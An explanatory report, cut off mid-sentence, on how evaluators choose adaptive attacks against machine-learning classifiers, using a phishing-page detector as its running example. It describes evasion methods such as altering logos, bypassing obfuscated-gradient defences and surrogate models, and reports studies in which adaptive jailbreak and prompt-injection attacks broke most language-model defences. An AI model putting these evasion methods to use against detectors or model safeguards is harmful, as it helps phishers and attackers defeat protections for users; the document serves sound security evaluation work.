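# Choosing which adaptive attacks to test against machine-learning classifiers

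## What is an adaptive threat model, and why must an evaluator choose one?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. Machine-learning (ML) classifiers learn to do this from examples, and security companies use them to detect spam, malicious software and fraudulent web pages. Some people profit when these classifiers are wrong, so they alter their inputs to cause errors. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks.

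An evaluator tests how secure a classifier is by attacking it, and must first decide what sort of attacker to imitate. A threat model specifies what that attacker wants, knows, can do and will try. In an adaptive threat model, the attacker may also change method in response to the defence.

### A detector of phishing pages

A phishing page imitates the login page of a familiar company, such as a bank, so that visitors type in their passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial detector of such pages. It contains several image classifiers for different tasks, such as matching a logo to a company or finding the form where visitors enter data. Together they produce a score for how confident the detector is that the page is phishing. The detector blocks or allows the page based on this score and sends uncertain cases to human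 analysts. A detector of this kind is the example from here on.

The classifiers are therefore only one component of the ML system, which also includes page collection, preprocessing, rules and the response. A phisher interacts only with the system as a whole, and some inputs may never reach a model. In network intrusion detection, for instance, traffic that matches a known signature typically takes a separate path without machine learning. Researchers tend to overlook this. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only 20% reported experiments on real ML systems.

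Suppose a phisher blurs a company's logo so that the detector no longer recognises it. This is an evasion attack, a change to an input at the time of use so that the classifier gets it wrong. (The meaning here is narrower than in general security usage, where "evasion" means getting past a detector by any route. Apruzzese and colleagues would reserve the word for that goal.) The altered page is an adversarial example, an input that someone deliberately alters to make a model err while it still serves the attacker's purpose. A blank page would also pass the detector, but it would not qualify because it would collect no passwords. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define the term more tightly and expect the altered input to resemble the original.

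Two other kinds of attack come up only briefly. Poisoning interferes with training, for example by adding phishing pages labelled "legitimate" to the training data. Model theft, or model extraction, uses a model's answers to recover information about the model.

### The four parts of a threat model

Researchers usually describe an attacker by its goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the description of each should cover the entire ML system.

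The phisher fools the detector to steal passwords. The page has to stay off the blocklist long enough for victims to arrive, and then it has to convince them, so getting past the detector doesn't help if the page looks broken to a bank's customers.

An attacker may know a model's training data, the features it uses and its learning algorithm. Phishers trying to evade a commercial detector know none of these, but they know their own page and the brand they are imitating, and they can guess that the detector examines logos and login forms.

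Phishers control everything about their page, including its text, images, code and address, but they have no control over the detector. Even seeing its output is laborious. With the commercial product that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, a phisher would have to subscribe, fetch the phishing page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. Until then, the phisher cannot tell whether the page has passed or the system has yet to process it. Querying was much easier in a 2021 evasion competition, where contestants could submit altered pages as often as they liked to seven phishing detectors, each of which returned a probability. Four teams got all ten assigned pages past all seven detectors. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model might have. In their terms, the phisher has full "testing data control", meaning control over inputs at the time of use,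 and a slow and partial form of "query access".

Strategy is how the attacker uses the rest. One phisher might blur logos by hand and see which pages escape detection. A more technical one might train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real detector, compute which pixel changes most reduce the surrogate's phishing score, and hope that the same changes work on the real detector. A third might ignore the classifiers and move the page to a new address whenever the old one is blocklisted.

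### The standard formula and what its budget measures

Much of the technical literature compresses the attacker into a single condition. Let f be the classifier, x an input that it classifies correctly and y the true class of x. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

Here x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a screenshot. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures how far apart two such lists are, and ε is the budget, the largest distance the evaluator lets the attacker move. The distance depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. For a detector with two classes and a phishing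 page as x, the condition f(x′) ≠ y means that the detector classifies the modified page as legitimate.

Vorobeychik's *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) gives a more general version. The attacker picks a change δ that brings the model's output as close as possible to the answer the attacker wants, subject to c(δ) ≤ ε, where c(δ) is the cost of making the change. A norm is one possible cost function. Alternatively, the attacker can look for the lowest-cost δ that makes a correctly detected malicious input pass as legitimate. The total cost of that δ is the minimal evasion cost.

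Norms are the most common way to penalise an attacker's changes to an input in spam, malware and intrusion detection, although Vorobeychik says it is widely understood that a norm "fails to capture actual constraints faced by attackers". Security papers long favoured ℓ1 and ℓ2, while computer-vision papers favoured ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Vorobeychik attributes the difference largely to the habits of the two fields, not to any analysis of threats.

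In computer vision, a small ε was meant to keep the change too faint for a person to see. But a phishing victim has no original to compare the page with. The phisher can take a minute to replace the logo with the company's name in plain type, and many visitors would think nothing of it, even though thousands of pixels change by large amounts. A shift of at most 8 levels per pixel is tiny, but to choose it well the phisher needs to know how an unseen model reacts to each pixel, and the change must then survive the rendering of the page and any preprocessing before the model. So the attack that is easier for the phisher has the larger ε. ε also doesn't measure the money or time an attack takes, or the risk of getting caught.

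*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, adopts a list of five situations from Gilmer and colleagues that differ in what they require of the altered input. It may have to be indistinguishable from the original, preserve the original's content, only look unsuspicious, or contain some required content, or it may face no constraint at all. A small ε fits the "indistinguishable" case. A phishing page has to look unsuspicious and contain a working form, which is a much looser requirement than being indistinguishable from an original.

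### Static and adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker tries to defeat a defence by designing or adjusting the attack around what they know or observe about it, whereas a static attacker does not take the defence into account. Suppose the defender adds a classifier that recognises the logos of companies that phishers often imitate. A static phisher keeps publishing the same pages, so the detection rate rises. An adaptive phisher notices that pages reach the blocklist sooner, suspects the logo is the cause, and crops it. If cropped logos stop working too, the phisher may remove the logo entirely.

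A static evaluation tests a defence only against a fixed set of attacks that were not designed for that defence. It therefore measures the detection rate against the static phisher but not against the adaptive one. This omission is serious because researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed static evaluations.

An adaptive threat model must specify what the attacker can find out once the defence is in place, how long that takes, and how the attacker can then change methods. These details are needed because adaptive attackers differ in how much they know. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the ML system, including its defences. That fits a researcher who has the code of a published defence. But a phisher who watches a blocklist and changes the page in response is also adapting, with very little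 information.

### Feasible and viable attacks

An evaluator can ask whether the attacker could carry out each attack on the list and whether it would be worth doing. Researchers often use words like "practical" and "realistic" without separating these two questions. For example, Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks, which need little or no knowledge of the system, the most practical kind. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious, saying that an attack that needs little knowledge but a sophisticated strategy may still be unrealistic if a simpler strategy achieves the same goal.

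This report distinguishes feasible attacks from viable ones, using definitions that are not standard in the field. An attack is feasible if the attacker has the access, knowledge, control over the input and time it needs. A feasible attack is viable if its expected gain exceeds its full cost and the attacker has no cheaper way to reach the same goal.

The surrogate-model attack is probably feasible for a phisher with the right skills, who could collect pages, train a surrogate and compute pixel changes on it. It is viable only if the extra passwords earn enough to cover the cost of the labour, and only if blurring the logo would not work as well more cheaply. (How to calculate that profit is a separate subject.) Viability can also change, because once the defender's system can handle blurred logos, the surrogate attack may be the cheapest one left.

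### Terms that hide the attacker's knowledge

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" usually describe how much an attacker knows, but papers define them differently. Apruzzese and colleagues compare the definitions. Co and colleagues define a black-box attacker as having no knowledge of the target model and no access to surrogate datasets, whereas the black-box attacker of Suya and colleagues "has access to pre-trained local models for the same task". In phishing, Co's attacker can do little more than publish pages and wait, while Suya's can practise on ready-made detectors. Tests against either attacker would be called "black-box", even though a product might withstand one and fail against the other.

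The term "white-box" is also used inconsistently. Shan and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. Hui and colleagues call almost the same attacker gray-box, as do Vassilev and colleagues in NIST's taxonomy. It is also often unclear whether these labels describe knowledge of the model alone or of the whole ML system. An attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about the preprocessing has only limited knowledge of the system.

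Apruzzese and colleagues would drop terms such as "white-box" and "black-box". They recommend saying instead whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge, and of which component. They also recommend specifying whether "access" means reading or writing and what form the output takes. Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose a more formal scheme, which divides the attacker's information into four categories (model, data, training and defence) and ranks the items in each. Roughly, one piece of information ranks above another if the attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. A model's parameters rank above its scores because anyone with the parameters can calculate the scores, and scores rank above labels alone for the same reason. Below, each use of the box terms comes with a statement of what the attacker knows.

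On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft of a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, open for comment until 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions instead of only returning an answer, and it uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". Like that edition, it sorts attacks by type of ML method, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Strategy is not among these headings, so an evaluator who starts from NIST's scheme has to add it. The 2025 edition is still the latest final text, and it has a separate part on predictive systems, such as phishing detectors.

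### More attacks than anyone can test

A phisher can change the wording, images, code and address of a page in any combination, and every new defence is a reason to try another combination. No test plan could cover even the research literature, in which Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. They also note that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, so an evaluator cannot replace testing with proof. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it presents as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

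The evaluator's budget, however, is finite. Each attack takes staff time to build and run, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept that companies will reasonably put the more common threats first. The result therefore depends partly on which attacks the evaluator leaves out. Barradas and colleagues, whose work the same review commends, tested FlowLens, a system that infers from network traffic which websites someone is visiting. They began with attackers who did not know FlowLens existed, and these attackers failed. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a complete success, but they went on to test attackers with more knowledge and greater capabilities.

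An evaluator can be right that attackers lack one kind of information and still underestimate them by overlooking another. When Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published attacks on image classifiers, they found that information about the target model had a disproportionate effect on success, but that attackers without it could do almost as well if they had information about the training data or the training process. For example, phishers may never see the parameters of a phishing detector, but if the defender trained it on public collections of phishing pages, they can download the same collections. An evaluator who assumes they lack this data too will make the detector look safer than it is.

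## Why is a fixed list of attacks not enough?

A defence can pass any fixed list of attacks and still be weak, so running the same standard attacks on every new defence and comparing the scores is not enough, even though it saves time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states as an informal theorem that, for any proposed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. If the list for the phishing detector contains only blurred logos, the defender can get an excellent score by training the logo classifier on blurred logos, but phishers will then switch to cropped logos, which the classifier may still miss.

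As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an attacker only has to find one way past a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack succeeds. Testing cannot show this, because an evaluator can at most try hard to break the defence and fail.

### What counts as an adaptive attack

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defence is fully specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model.

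The evaluator has to design the attack after the defender has built the defence. If the defender repairs the defence after an evaluation, the evaluator has to design another attack with the repair in mind. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data in machine learning, which developers hold back until the end because a model tuned on it would score better on it than on new data.

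The threat model limits both what the defender claims and what the attacker may do. If a defender claims robustness to pixel shifts of up to 8 levels, an attack that shifts pixels by 20 levels does not refute the claim. Within the limit, the attacker may do anything, including things the defender never thought of. For a research defence, Athalye and colleagues want the attacker to have at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and query access, so they would not accept a threat model in which the attacker can only watch a blocklist.

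### Scoring each input by its worst attack

Once the evaluator has several attacks, the results need combining. The usual measure is accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attacker has altered them. Suppose an evaluator tries two attacks on four phishing pages:

| Attack | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
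| Blur the logo | evades | evades | detected | detected | 50% |
| Crop the logo | detected | detected | evades | evades | 50% |
| Whichever works | evades | evades | evades | evades | 0% |

Reporting the stronger of the two attacks would give 50%, although every page has a version that gets through. Athalye and colleagues recommend using the best attack for each input, which gives 0%. Let s(a, x) be 1 if the detector still classifies page x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. With n pages, the two scores are

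attack by attack: minₐ (1/n) Σₓ s(a, x) = 50%

input by input: (1/n) Σₓ minₐ s(a, x) = 0%.

The input-by-input score can never be higher than the other score, and adding an attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The input-by-input score assumes that the attacker can try every attack on every input. A phisher would have to publish two versions of each page and keep the one that gets past the classifier. The score correctly reflects what gets through, but it leaves out the cost of publishing the extra page.

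### Defences that only hid the gradient

Researchers usually compute evasion attacks on images with the help of a gradient. They choose a loss L, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient of L gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The most common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

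xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that increases the loss, and Proj brings the result back within the budget ε.

A defence can make this method fail without making the classifier more robust. Suppose the phishing detector rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before it looks for logos. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD does not move. Altered pages that would fool the detector still exist, but PGD no longer finds them. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients.

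To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness to a white-box attacker, here one who knows the model and the defence but not the random choices the defence makes when it runs. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, while staying within each original paper's threat model.

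The attackers chose their method according to what had spoiled the gradient. For steps like rounding, they ran the defence normally but replaced the step with a smooth function when computing the gradient, often one that leaves the image unchanged. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. One of these defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging reduced the accuracy to 0%. A third group of defences used such long chains of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. The accuracy of one of these, PixelDefend, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

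The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not push either defence's accuracy below what its designers had claimed. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when attacks could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 255. Adversarial training has continued to withstand attacks since, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists its drawbacks: it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not generalise to other threat models.

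An evaluator can often spot obfuscated gradients from results that make no sense. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step, and an attack that uses the gradient should beat one that doesn't. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Allowing larger perturbations should raise the success rate, and allowing unlimited ones should raise it to 100%. If any of these expectations fails, the attack probably needs repair, and its low success rate is not evidence that the defence works.

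### How to build an adaptive attack

Researchers followed the advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, designers tested almost none of their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. To see whether this had helped, Tramèr's team selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences, taking only one wherever several shared the same idea, and reported on every one. They broke all thirteen with well-known techniques.

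The problem was how the designers used those techniques. Many took an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence and ran it unchanged, which made it a static attack because it wasn't designed for the new defence.

Tramèr and colleagues describe how they arrived at each attack, including the attempts that failed. They first read the defence's paper and code to find reasons it might still be vulnerable. One defence combined several classifiers whose outputs together formed a code word for each class, so that a few wrong outputs would not change the answer. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure is suspicious because a perturbation of that size can turn any image plain grey, leaving no information about its class.

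The next task is to find the part that makes standard attacks fail. In the code, Tramèr and colleagues found a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradient numerically unstable and had nothing to do with the idea behind the defence. They removed those steps when computing the attack and chose a loss that was easier to optimize, and accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way, which brought accuracy below 5%.

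The attack also needs an objective that matches what the attacker wants. In another defence, a classifier names a class, and a separate detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the detector scores of wrong classes in general. Only the detector for the named class could reject the image, so the attack used its small budget on detectors that did not matter. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class, made the classifier name it, raised the score of that class's detector, and repeated this for every wrong class. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images by mistake.

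Judging attacks on the phishing detector by whether they fool the logo classifier would be the same mistake. An attack could fool that classifier every time and still only get pages sent to an analyst instead of blocked. The attack has to aim for a combined score low enough for the detector to allow the page.

Finally, the evaluator has to check that the attack has converged, meaning that more steps or more starting points would hardly improve it. Against the defence with separate detectors, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 200 and used ten random starts, and accuracy dropped by only about one more percentage point. The original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All, another of the thirteen defences, had stopped after 20 to 40 steps. This defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so the output jumps with the slightest change to the image, which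 makes the gradient at any single point useless. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves without the defence.

### Can software do this work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must design them by hand for each defence. If so, good evaluation will always be slow and depend on a few experts.

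In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested how far the design of adaptive attacks could be automated. They noticed that experts reuse the same parts, and sorted these into attack algorithms with their settings, changes to the network that make it easier to attack, and losses. Their program first looks for a change to the network that helps a default attack. It then tries 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on a small sample of inputs, retests the best ones on larger samples, and keeps the best of those. It repeats the search on the inputs still unbroken until it has a sequence of three attacks, which suits the input-by-input score.

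On 10 of 24 defended models, the program broke an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the test inputs compared with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that many researchers use as a standard test. On the other 14, the two were about equally strong, and the program's attacks were typically twice as fast. The large gains came on models with unusual defences. Most of the models with little or no difference used ordinary gradients or variants of adversarial training, where a fixed list already works well.

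Yao and colleagues could also compare the program with attacks that experts had built by hand for three defences. The second and third defences below reject suspicious inputs. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Expert's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
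| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |

In the first comparison, the algorithm behind the expert's attack had been removed from the components available to the program, so the program found a different attack that was almost as good. In the third, the program beat the experts, but it needed a sequence of eight attacks; with three it reached only 39.54%. A longer time limit also helped. On k-Winners-Take-All at half the usual budget, the default search left 63.56% accuracy, and a longer search left 17.70%.

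So the claim that automation is impossible was too strong. A program can do much of the trial and error that Tramèr and colleagues did by hand. This doesn't refute their more careful claim that no tool can evaluate every defence comprehensively, because people had invented all the parts, and Yao and colleagues concede that the set of parts is incomplete. AI agents have since begun to invent attacks too. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models. But any such search optimises the goal it starts with, and a new defence can make the usual goal the wrong one.

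### When the standard tool measures the wrong goal

This happened with the defence introduced in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), which gives a classifier with K classes K extra "dummy" classes, one for each real class. Training steers ordinary inputs towards their real class and adversarial examples towards the matching dummy class. When the classifier picks a dummy class, the system reports the matching real class.

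Let z_y be the classifier's score for the true class y, and z_{y+K} its score for the paired dummy. AutoAttack tries to make any other class score higher than the true one:

z_y < max z_i over all i ≠ y.

The easiest way to achieve this is to raise the dummy's score, but the system then translates the dummy back into the correct answer. To cause a real error, some other class has to beat both:

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < max z_i over all i other than y and y + K.

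Suppose a phishing detector with this defence scores an altered page 2 for "phishing", 3 for the phishing dummy, 1 for "legitimate" and 0 for the legitimate dummy. The phishing dummy outscores "phishing", which is AutoAttack's goal, but the detector still blocks the page because it counts the dummy as phishing.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that lowers both scores at once and concentrates on whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8 levels out of 255, the best-known version of the defence kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack's 4,900 steps. It kept 32.01% under 100 steps of the new attack and 29.52% under 1,000 steps of a stronger version. Accuracy also fell for two other versions of the defence, from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. More computing time would not have helped AutoAttack, because it was pushing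 images towards a class that did the defence no harm. An evaluator has to check how the system turns scores into a final answer before trusting any tool's definition of success.

### The same mistake with language models

The same thing has happened with defences for large language models. They address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developers' rules, and prompt injections, in which text planted by an outsider changes what the model does for its user. Designers often test these defences on fixed collections of attacks that worked on earlier models.

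*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 such defences. Some add instructions to the model's input, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs with a separate classifier, and some rely on a secret the attacker supposedly does not know. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to succeed, adapted it, and mostly used the defence's original tests. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked defences by hand.

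Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues, using adaptive attacks, got above 90% against most of the defences. Attack success rose from as low as 1% under a static test to above 95% against two defences that add instructions, and from 2% to 96% against one that trains the model on attacks. A filter called PIGuard did best, but 71% of attacks still succeeded against it. MELON, which relies on a secret, let through 76% of attacks by an attacker unaware of the defence and 95% by one who knew exactly how it worked. In a subset of cases that both people and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

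The tests differ too much to rank the defences by these numbers. The attackers also had advantages that an outsider may lack. They had ample computing power, which not everyone considers a fair assumption, and in the tests of the filters the automated attack received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. But the gap between 2% and 96% is too wide for details of the test to explain. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) similarly reports that attacks designed for eight prompt injection defences broke all eight.

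### Attacks that adjust while they run

In most of this work, a researcher studies a defence, designs an attack for it and runs the attack unchanged. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer et al., 2023) calls such an attack "adapted", and calls an attack "self-adaptive" if it changes its own settings in response to what the system does. For example, a phisher who learns that the detector matches logos, and from then on replaces every logo with plain type, is using an adapted attack. A phisher whose software publishes many variants, records how long each stays off the blocklist and makes more of the ones that last is using a self-adaptive attack.

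The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks matters most when the defence reacts to the attacker. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues studied attackers who can send images to a classifier and see only the class it returns. These attackers send long runs of similar images, so a defence can watch for similarity. Their own defence compares each image with the last one it judged hostile and, if the two are close, returns the second most likely class instead of the most likely one. Blacklight, an earlier defence, also looks for similar queries.

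They took two existing attacks, BAGS and HSJA, and used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to adjust settings such as the step size according to the system's answers. An attack succeeded if it produced the chosen wrong class with an image within an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the original, using at most 5,000 queries. These are the success rates over 100 trials on CIFAR-10, against a model without adversarial training:

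| Defence | BAGS, fixed | BAGS, self-adjusting | HSJA, fixed | HSJA, self-adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Similarity defence with fixed settings | 0% | 93% | 7% | 85% |
| Blacklight | 0% | 98% | 15% | 78% |
| Similarity defence that also learns | 0% | 5% | 0% | 23% |

The figures for BAGS overstate how much of the gain comes from evading the defence, because adjusting its poor default settings raised success from 5% to 100% even against an undefended model. HSJA gives a cleaner comparison because it always succeeded against the undefended model. Its rise from 7% to 85% therefore reflects its ability to get around the defence. An evaluator who had tested only the fixed version of HSJA would have concluded that the defence worked.

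The last row gives the attacker's best result when attack and defence learned at the same time. This result ranged from 1% to 36% across two image datasets and models with and without adversarial training. But the defence has to keep learning. When the researchers froze a trained defence and let BAGS learn against it, the attack's success on CIFAR-10 rose back to 30%.

Self-adjusting attacks must query the classifier repeatedly, up to 5,000 times per image in these trials and many more during training. Contestants in the 2021 phishing competition had that kind of access, but a phisher watching a blocklist does not.

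## Which attacks could an adversary actually carry out?

An evaluator can judge whether an attack is feasible by comparing what it requires with what the attacker has. The first things to check are whether the attacker can reach the part of the ML system that the attack targets and knows enough about it. The evaluator can then check whether the attacker can make the necessary change to a real page, file or traffic flow, find out whether it worked, and finish before the system changes.

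An adversary can carry out an attack only if they have the access, knowledge, control over the input, feedback and time it requires. If they lack one of these, they may be able to change the attack to use another resource instead, such as similar training data in place of the model's parameters.

Researchers often measure feedback by counting queries, but this can make a slow attack look easier than a fast one. Apruzzese and colleagues report that in the 2021 phishing competition, the winning two-person team used only 320 queries but made its last submission on day 42. A contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12.

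### An intruder's power over a detector

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked through such checks for systems that scan an organisation's network traffic for signs of an attack. They assume that the attacker has already taken over a computer inside the network and wants to keep using it unnoticed. The attacker's "power" is its knowledge of, or control over, five elements:

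| Element | Possible forms | Most realistic form |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | no access, read, write | no access |
| Feature set | no, partial or full knowledge | partial knowledge |
| Detection model | no, partial or full knowledge | no knowledge |
| Oracle (answers to the attacker's queries) | none, limited, unlimited | none |
| Manipulation depth | real traffic, or the features computed from it | real traffic |

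An organisation that trains its own detector usually keeps the training data on a well-protected machine. If it buys the detector, an attacker would have to break into the vendor's network to reach that data. Regular retraining on recent traffic gives an attacker an indirect way to add training data, but the attacker can't tell whether the detector learned from it.

Features are easier to guess. Detectors of this kind all analyse packets or summaries of connections, so an expert can assume that the duration of a connection probably matters. An adversary will probably know something about the detector, but not everything.

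The model runs on a machine that only a few devices can contact. Even an intruder who reached that machine might not find readable source code. An intruder who could modify the detector would already have defeated the organisation's defences, so they would have no reason to fool it.

Using the detector as an oracle is difficult. Every query is suspicious traffic that may trigger another defence, so the attacker has to send queries slowly, perhaps over days or weeks. The alerts also go to the administrators, though the attacker can see the result if the system automatically blocks what it detects or if the attacker gets into the logs. Otherwise, the attacker could buy the same commercial product and test it privately without limit, although the target may have configured its copy differently.

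Manipulation depth is where the attacker makes the change. An intruder can edit features directly only by controlling the component that computes them. Otherwise, the intruder has to change the traffic, for example by adding delays to make a connection last longer.

Apruzzese and colleagues applied these criteria to attacks published up to March 2021. Few of the attacks changed real traffic, and many assumed unlimited queries or full knowledge of the features and the model. The team considered an attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward the most realistic. The attacker knew only some of the features and got no feedback, but still cut the detection rate from 99.9% to 70% by changing real traffic. An attack by Wu and colleagues evaded detection in almost 80% of cases with a few dozen queries. Apruzzese's team judged it realistic but less feasible, because it needs an oracle. Li and colleagues cut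 accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50% by poisoning, but they assumed the attacker could read and add to the training data and knew every feature. Apruzzese's team called these assumptions unrealistic.

The ranking is based on arguments about how organisations deploy these detectors, not on a count of successful intrusions, and it may not apply to other products. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of the phishing detector in Google Chrome. Attackers could not read its code, but they could open as many test pages as they liked in their own browser and see whether a warning appeared. Researchers who did this worked out the algorithm, its parameters and the most important features. They then disguised a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. An attacker would get almost no feedback from a detector on a vendor's server.

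Later work on intrusion detection comes to similar conclusions about outsiders. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed attacks published since 2022 and found three approaches with some practical promise, each with a catch:

- Attackers can add random bytes to packets without any knowledge or feedback, but this sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect.
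- They can infer the detector's behaviour from side effects such as response times. These vary with the load on the network, and the long observation increases the risk of discovery.
- They can train a surrogate on intercepted traffic, but the published version of this attack assumes access to half of the target's training data.

elShehaby and Matrawy also question threat models in which an intruder controls the detection system well enough to query it freely. Such an intruder could find a working change by trial and error and would not need gradients. In another paper, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, grant the attacker full knowledge anyway, as a deliberate worst case, while calling it highly unrealistic.

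### From a list of numbers to a working page

An attacker controls the input by altering a real object, such as a web page, but the classifier computes on numbers derived from that object. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this conversion as x = φ(z), where z is the object and x is its list of features. An attack in feature space finds a change δ such that the classifier gets x + δ wrong. The attack is useful only if the attacker can also produce a working object whose features are x + δ, or close enough to cause the same error.

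An attacker can easily construct a digital image with chosen features, because they can set each pixel separately. In other domains there is often no way to calculate the object from its features. Suppose a phishing detector counts the forms on a page and looks up the age of its web address. A feature-space attack might change these values to zero forms and ten years. But the phisher needs a form to collect passwords and can't make a newly registered address older.

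Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on an attack in problem space, the space of real objects.

The first constraint is the set of available transformations, meaning the changes the attacker can make. A phisher can add, remove or edit almost anything on the page, but cannot change the history of the page's web address. Attackers on a network have less freedom, because some of the classifier's features describe replies from the target's server, which the attacker does not directly control.

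The altered object must also preserve the semantics that matter to the attacker. Since nobody can prove in general that two programs behave identically, Pierazzi's team define preservation as passing a set of tests. An evaluator could test a phishing page by opening it in common browsers, entering a made-up password and checking that the password reaches the phisher's server.

Plausibility means the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it, and checking this often requires human judges. An evaluator could show the page to customers of the imitated bank and ask whether they would log in. A page covered with coloured noise would probably fail this test.

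Finally, the change has to survive preprocessing that doesn't use machine learning. The phishing detector might shrink the screenshot, compress it or remove invisible text before any classifier processes the page. If it removes invisible text, hidden words copied from a legitimate site would have no effect. Pierazzi's team found this weakness in an earlier attack on Android malware detectors. The attack only added entries to the file where an app declares its permissions and components, and a simple program could find and remove permissions that the app never uses.

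The constraints turn the search for an attack into an optimisation problem. Let T be a sequence of changes and 𝒯 the set of changes available. For two classes, let f be the score for "phishing" minus the score for "legitimate", so that the page passes when f is negative. The attacker tries to

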